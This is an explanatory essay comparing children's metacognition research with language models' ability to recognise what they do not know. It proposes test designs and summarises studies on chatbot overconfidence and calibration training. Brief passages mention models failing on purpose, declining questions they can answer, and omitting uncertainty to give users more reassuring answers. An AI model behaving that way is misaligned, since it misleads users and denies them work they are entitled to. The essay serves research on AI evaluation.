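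The easiest way to adapt the children's task is to tell a model that someone has put one of three toys in a box, then ask whether it knows which. The tester must leave the answer out of the prompt, because the role-playing study shows that telling a model which character lacks a piece of information doesn't stop the model from using it. But a model can pass this version just by noticing that the text doesn't identify the toy, which requires careful reading but no insight into its own memory.

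A harder version would store the facts in the model's weights. Researchers could invent 600 countries and train a model on short documents about them:

- For 200 countries, the documents describe three cities and identify one as the capital. This is the full-knowledge control.
- For 200, they describe three cities but don't identify the capital.
- For 200, they describe the country but mention no cities.

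Each city should appear equally often, so that the capitals don't stand out as more familiar. Researchers should train several copies of the model, each with a different random assignment of countries to groups, in case some names are more familiar than others.

The researchers would then start a new conversation, without the documents, and ask the model whether it knows or doesn't know which city is the capital. In another conversation, they would require it to name the capital. If it doesn't get nearly all the control countries right, the training has failed and the test can't begin. Kim and colleagues made a similar check by having the children name all the toys at the end.

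The table shows some hypothetical results, as the percentage of countries whose capital the model claims to know.

| Learned the capital | Learned only the candidates | Learned no cities | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | 5 | Passes |
| 95 | 60 | 5 | Fails: knowing the candidates creates false certainty |
| 95 | 90 | 90 | Fails: claims to know almost everything |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | Fails the control: denies knowledge it has |

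The model would make the children's mistake if its rate of claiming to know the answer were at least 10 percentage points higher when it had learned the candidates than when it had learned no cities. Every such claim would be false, because no document contains the answer in either case. With 200 countries in each group and a true rate of 5% in both, a gap of 10 points would very rarely occur by chance.

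Meyer and colleagues used a strict scoring rule that counts only clear denials of knowledge, and this rule would also work for models. Testers should report the model's first replies separately from its replies to any follow-up question.

Park and colleagues taught a model invented facts and asked whether it knew them. No one seems to have tried adding questions for which the model has learned the possible answers but not which one is right.

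### When somebody depends on the answer

Meyer and colleagues found that three-year-olds were somewhat more willing to admit they didn't know an answer when a partner needed it. The difference could be due to chance, so the finding is uncertain even for children.

A tester could ask a model the same question twice, once as an examiner who already knows the answer and once as a traveller who will book a flight based on the reply. The two prompts should give the model equal permission to say "I don't know". Meyer could not ensure this in the comparison with earlier experiments.

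Such a test would help show whether a model gives wrong answers because it doesn't recognise its errors, or recognises them but answers anyway because its training rewarded it for pleasing people. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* raises this question. If the traveller's need makes the model withhold mainly wrong answers, the model had information about its errors that it wasn't using with the examiner. If it withholds right and wrong answers equally, the traveller's need has only made it more cautious.

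Existing experiments have varied the stakes of a question more than who asks it. Servajean and Servajean found that models gave an answer less readily when the prompt described it as risky. Tahermazandarani and colleagues tried medical warnings, which barely changed the models' stated confidence.

Steyvers and Peters describe a method that rewards a model for conveying its uncertainty accurately to a listener, which made its stated confidence better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. This shows that a listener can provide a useful training signal, but not that the model responds to what a particular person needs. The paper also cites evidence that people prefer answers that express no uncertainty, and that training on these preferences may teach models to leave it out. A worried user might then get a more reassuring answer rather than a franker one. There is little reason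 to expect models to behave like the children in this respect.

### Feedback, experience and overconfidence

Feedback made the preschoolers in Urban and Urban's experiments less overconfident about the next problem, but not reliably better at spotting their wrong answers. Training can have a similar effect on a model. When Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B to match its confidence to its accuracy, its calibration improved far more than its sensitivity, which is its ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

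The parallel is strong because it doesn't depend on children and models sharing a mechanism. Lowering every confidence rating can correct overconfidence in both people and models without separating right answers from wrong ones. Developers should therefore reward a model for judging each answer correctly, and measure sensitivity as well as calibration. This has already worked better for models than for children, since rewarding the same model for both its answers and its judgements of them raised its sensitivity much more. Models also get far more practice, often thousands of questions, while the first-graders in Buehler's study had only six short sessions.

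People can also revise their confidence without feedback, by noticing how a task went. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots do the same. In three of the five studies, people and chatbots practised a game with feedback, predicted their scores, then played without feedback and estimated how well they had done. The games involved identifying 20 sketches, answering 22 trivia questions and answering 30 questions about an unnamed university.

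The table shows the average gap between the estimates and the true scores, before and after each game. The chatbot versions varied between games.

| | Sketches | Trivia | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 → 2.4 | 3.5 → 3.7 | 4.8 → 4.3 |
| ChatGPT | 1.5 → 3.7 | 3.4 → 3.4 | 6.4 → 6.6 |
| Gemini | 9.1 → 13.5 | 4.9 → 6.7 | 1.6 → 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet | – | 2.2 → 1.4 | 1.1 → 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku | – | 2.5 → 2.1 | 4.0 → 3.6 |

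Gemini was the most extreme case. It predicted that it would identify 10 of the 20 sketches, identified about one, and afterwards estimated that it had identified 14.

*AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, an article by Bittel published by Carnegie Mellon University, reports that only the people seemed able to adjust their expectations, but the results are less clear-cut. People's estimates improved reliably only in the sketch game, while Haiku's improved in both of its games and Sonnet's in one. After the trivia game, people thought they had got 9.7 answers right, though they could expect to get 11 by guessing because each question had two possible answers.

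Haiku's results also show that a model can estimate its total score well without recognising which of its answers are wrong. After the trivia game it estimated its score at 13.7, close to the true average of 13.2. But its confidence in individual answers separated right from wrong no better than chance, with an area under the curve of 0.48. People did no better, at 0.50, while Sonnet reached 0.65.

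These comparisons used models from 2024 and early 2025, so they are a poor guide to current ones. Cash and colleagues also acknowledge that repeated conversations with one chatbot are less independent of each other than different people are. A hundred runs of Haiku are therefore better evidence about Haiku than about language models in general.

### Recall, recognition and monitoring

Some people with amnesia have poor recall but an accurate feeling of knowing, so a single memory score would misrepresent them. A single score can misrepresent models too, since a model that knows more can be worse at telling what it knows. The need for separate scores carries over to models better than any other finding about people, because it concerns measurement rather than how a mind works. Several researchers already report a model's accuracy separately from its sensitivity, which is how well it can tell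 what it knows from what it doesn't.

Recognition may need to be scored separately from recall. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes cases in which a model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, although a probe ranked that answer above all the wrong ones. If the model replied that it didn't know, that would be true of what it could recall but not of what it had stored. A person who couldn't recall an answer they had stored might still have a strong feeling of knowing it.

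Researchers could use Hart's method to test whether models have anything similar, starting with questions a model can't answer. This would be better evidence of recognition than a probe's ranking, because the model itself would have to choose the answer.

### Building Flavell's monitoring stage into a prompt

Some researchers have borrowed psychological theory as well as tests. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) turned the theories of Flavell and of Nelson and Narens into step-by-step procedures for language models, but did not test the procedures. *Before you ‹think›, monitor* (Oh, 2025) then implemented Flavell's theory as a series of prompts for Llama-3.1-8B.

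The model first rates a problem's difficulty from 0 to 1 without solving it. It then picks one of 20 strategies and attempts a solution. A higher difficulty rating allows a longer solution, up to 800 tokens instead of 400, and slightly raises the temperature. Finally, the model scores its solution for coherence, plausibility, consistency and whether it answers the question. If the average score is below 0.85, it starts again with a new difficulty rating, for at most three rounds.

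On 659 grade-school mathematics problems, this method got 75.4% right. Two methods that check or revise solutions without first assessing the problem got 68.4% and 67.1%. The extra steps made this method slower, averaging 9.6 seconds per problem compared with 7.0 and 7.5 for the other two.

The gain may come from the list of 20 strategies rather than from monitoring. The list came from an earlier project in which GPT-4 labelled the skills needed for problems from the same collection, and the other two methods did not have it. Oh did not test the strategies without the difficulty rating. The experiment also covered only one small model and one kind of problem, without repeated runs.

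It did not test abstention either. If no solution reaches 0.85, the system gives the one with the highest score. A simple follow-up could have the system decline to answer in those cases, and test whether the solutions it withheld were wrong more often than the ones it gave. Oh warns that the model's own ratings may not reflect its internal calculations, so the scores might be too unreliable for this.

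### The case against the analogy

A model learns the words "I don't know" from text that people wrote. This text can teach it which questions people generally find hard, but not which facts the model itself has failed to store. Cash and colleagues suggest that models may simply repeat the kinds of confidence judgement found in their training text.

Their results only partly fit this idea. In the sketch game, people and ChatGPT were overconfident about the same words, with a correlation of 0.91, but the trivia game showed no reliable relationship. The sketch result could also arise without copying if some sketches misled both people and ChatGPT. Steyvers and Peters also cite a study in which models predicted their own behaviour better than they predicted that of other models, which is hard to explain if models only imitate human text. A similar test could check whether a model predicts its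 own errors better than another model can.

Children can also draw on memories of years of successes and failures, whereas a chatbot often starts a conversation with no record of how its earlier answers turned out. Oh and Gobet point out that Flavell's theory similarly has no explicit place to store results from one attempt to the next, so it can't explain how someone decides to give up after repeated failures. Developers could give a model a log of its past results. Oppenheimer, who worked on the chatbot study, told Bittel that models might do better with thousands or millions of trials.

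Developers can also train a model's answers and its confidence at the same time, which no teacher can do with a child. The order in which children acquire these abilities is therefore a poor guide to the right order for a model. Joint training creates problems that studies of children don't prepare researchers for, such as models that fail on purpose or stop answering questions they can answer.

Even when people and models behave alike, the causes may differ. Cash and colleagues argue that people judge their answers partly by how the task felt, for instance how easily an answer came to mind, and that models have no such feelings. But a model's token probabilities and activations depend on how it arrived at an answer and help to predict errors, so it could have a useful signal without a feeling.

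Steyvers and Peters note a possible similarity between human and model confidence. On one theory, people feel sure when the candidate answers they generate agree with each other, and researchers can estimate a model's confidence in a similar way, by sampling several answers and checking whether they agree. But Steyvers and Peters add that human confidence seems to require a separate assessment of one's first judgement, which a model may not make unless prompted.

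These objections apply more to borrowing psychologists' explanations than to borrowing their tests. A control condition that gives a model all the information it needs can expose one that always says it doesn't know, whether it learned to do so from text or from rewards. Asking a model to answer the questions it declined shows whether it was more likely to decline those it would have got wrong, whatever the cause. Psychologists already use such comparisons with infants, who cannot explain their choices.

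Test designs carry over to models much better than age norms do. Passing a partial-ignorance test would not show that a model is at the level of a six-year-old, because the model might still fail tasks that most three-year-olds pass. Testers also need controls that studies of children don't need, such as new names for anything that appears in a published experiment.
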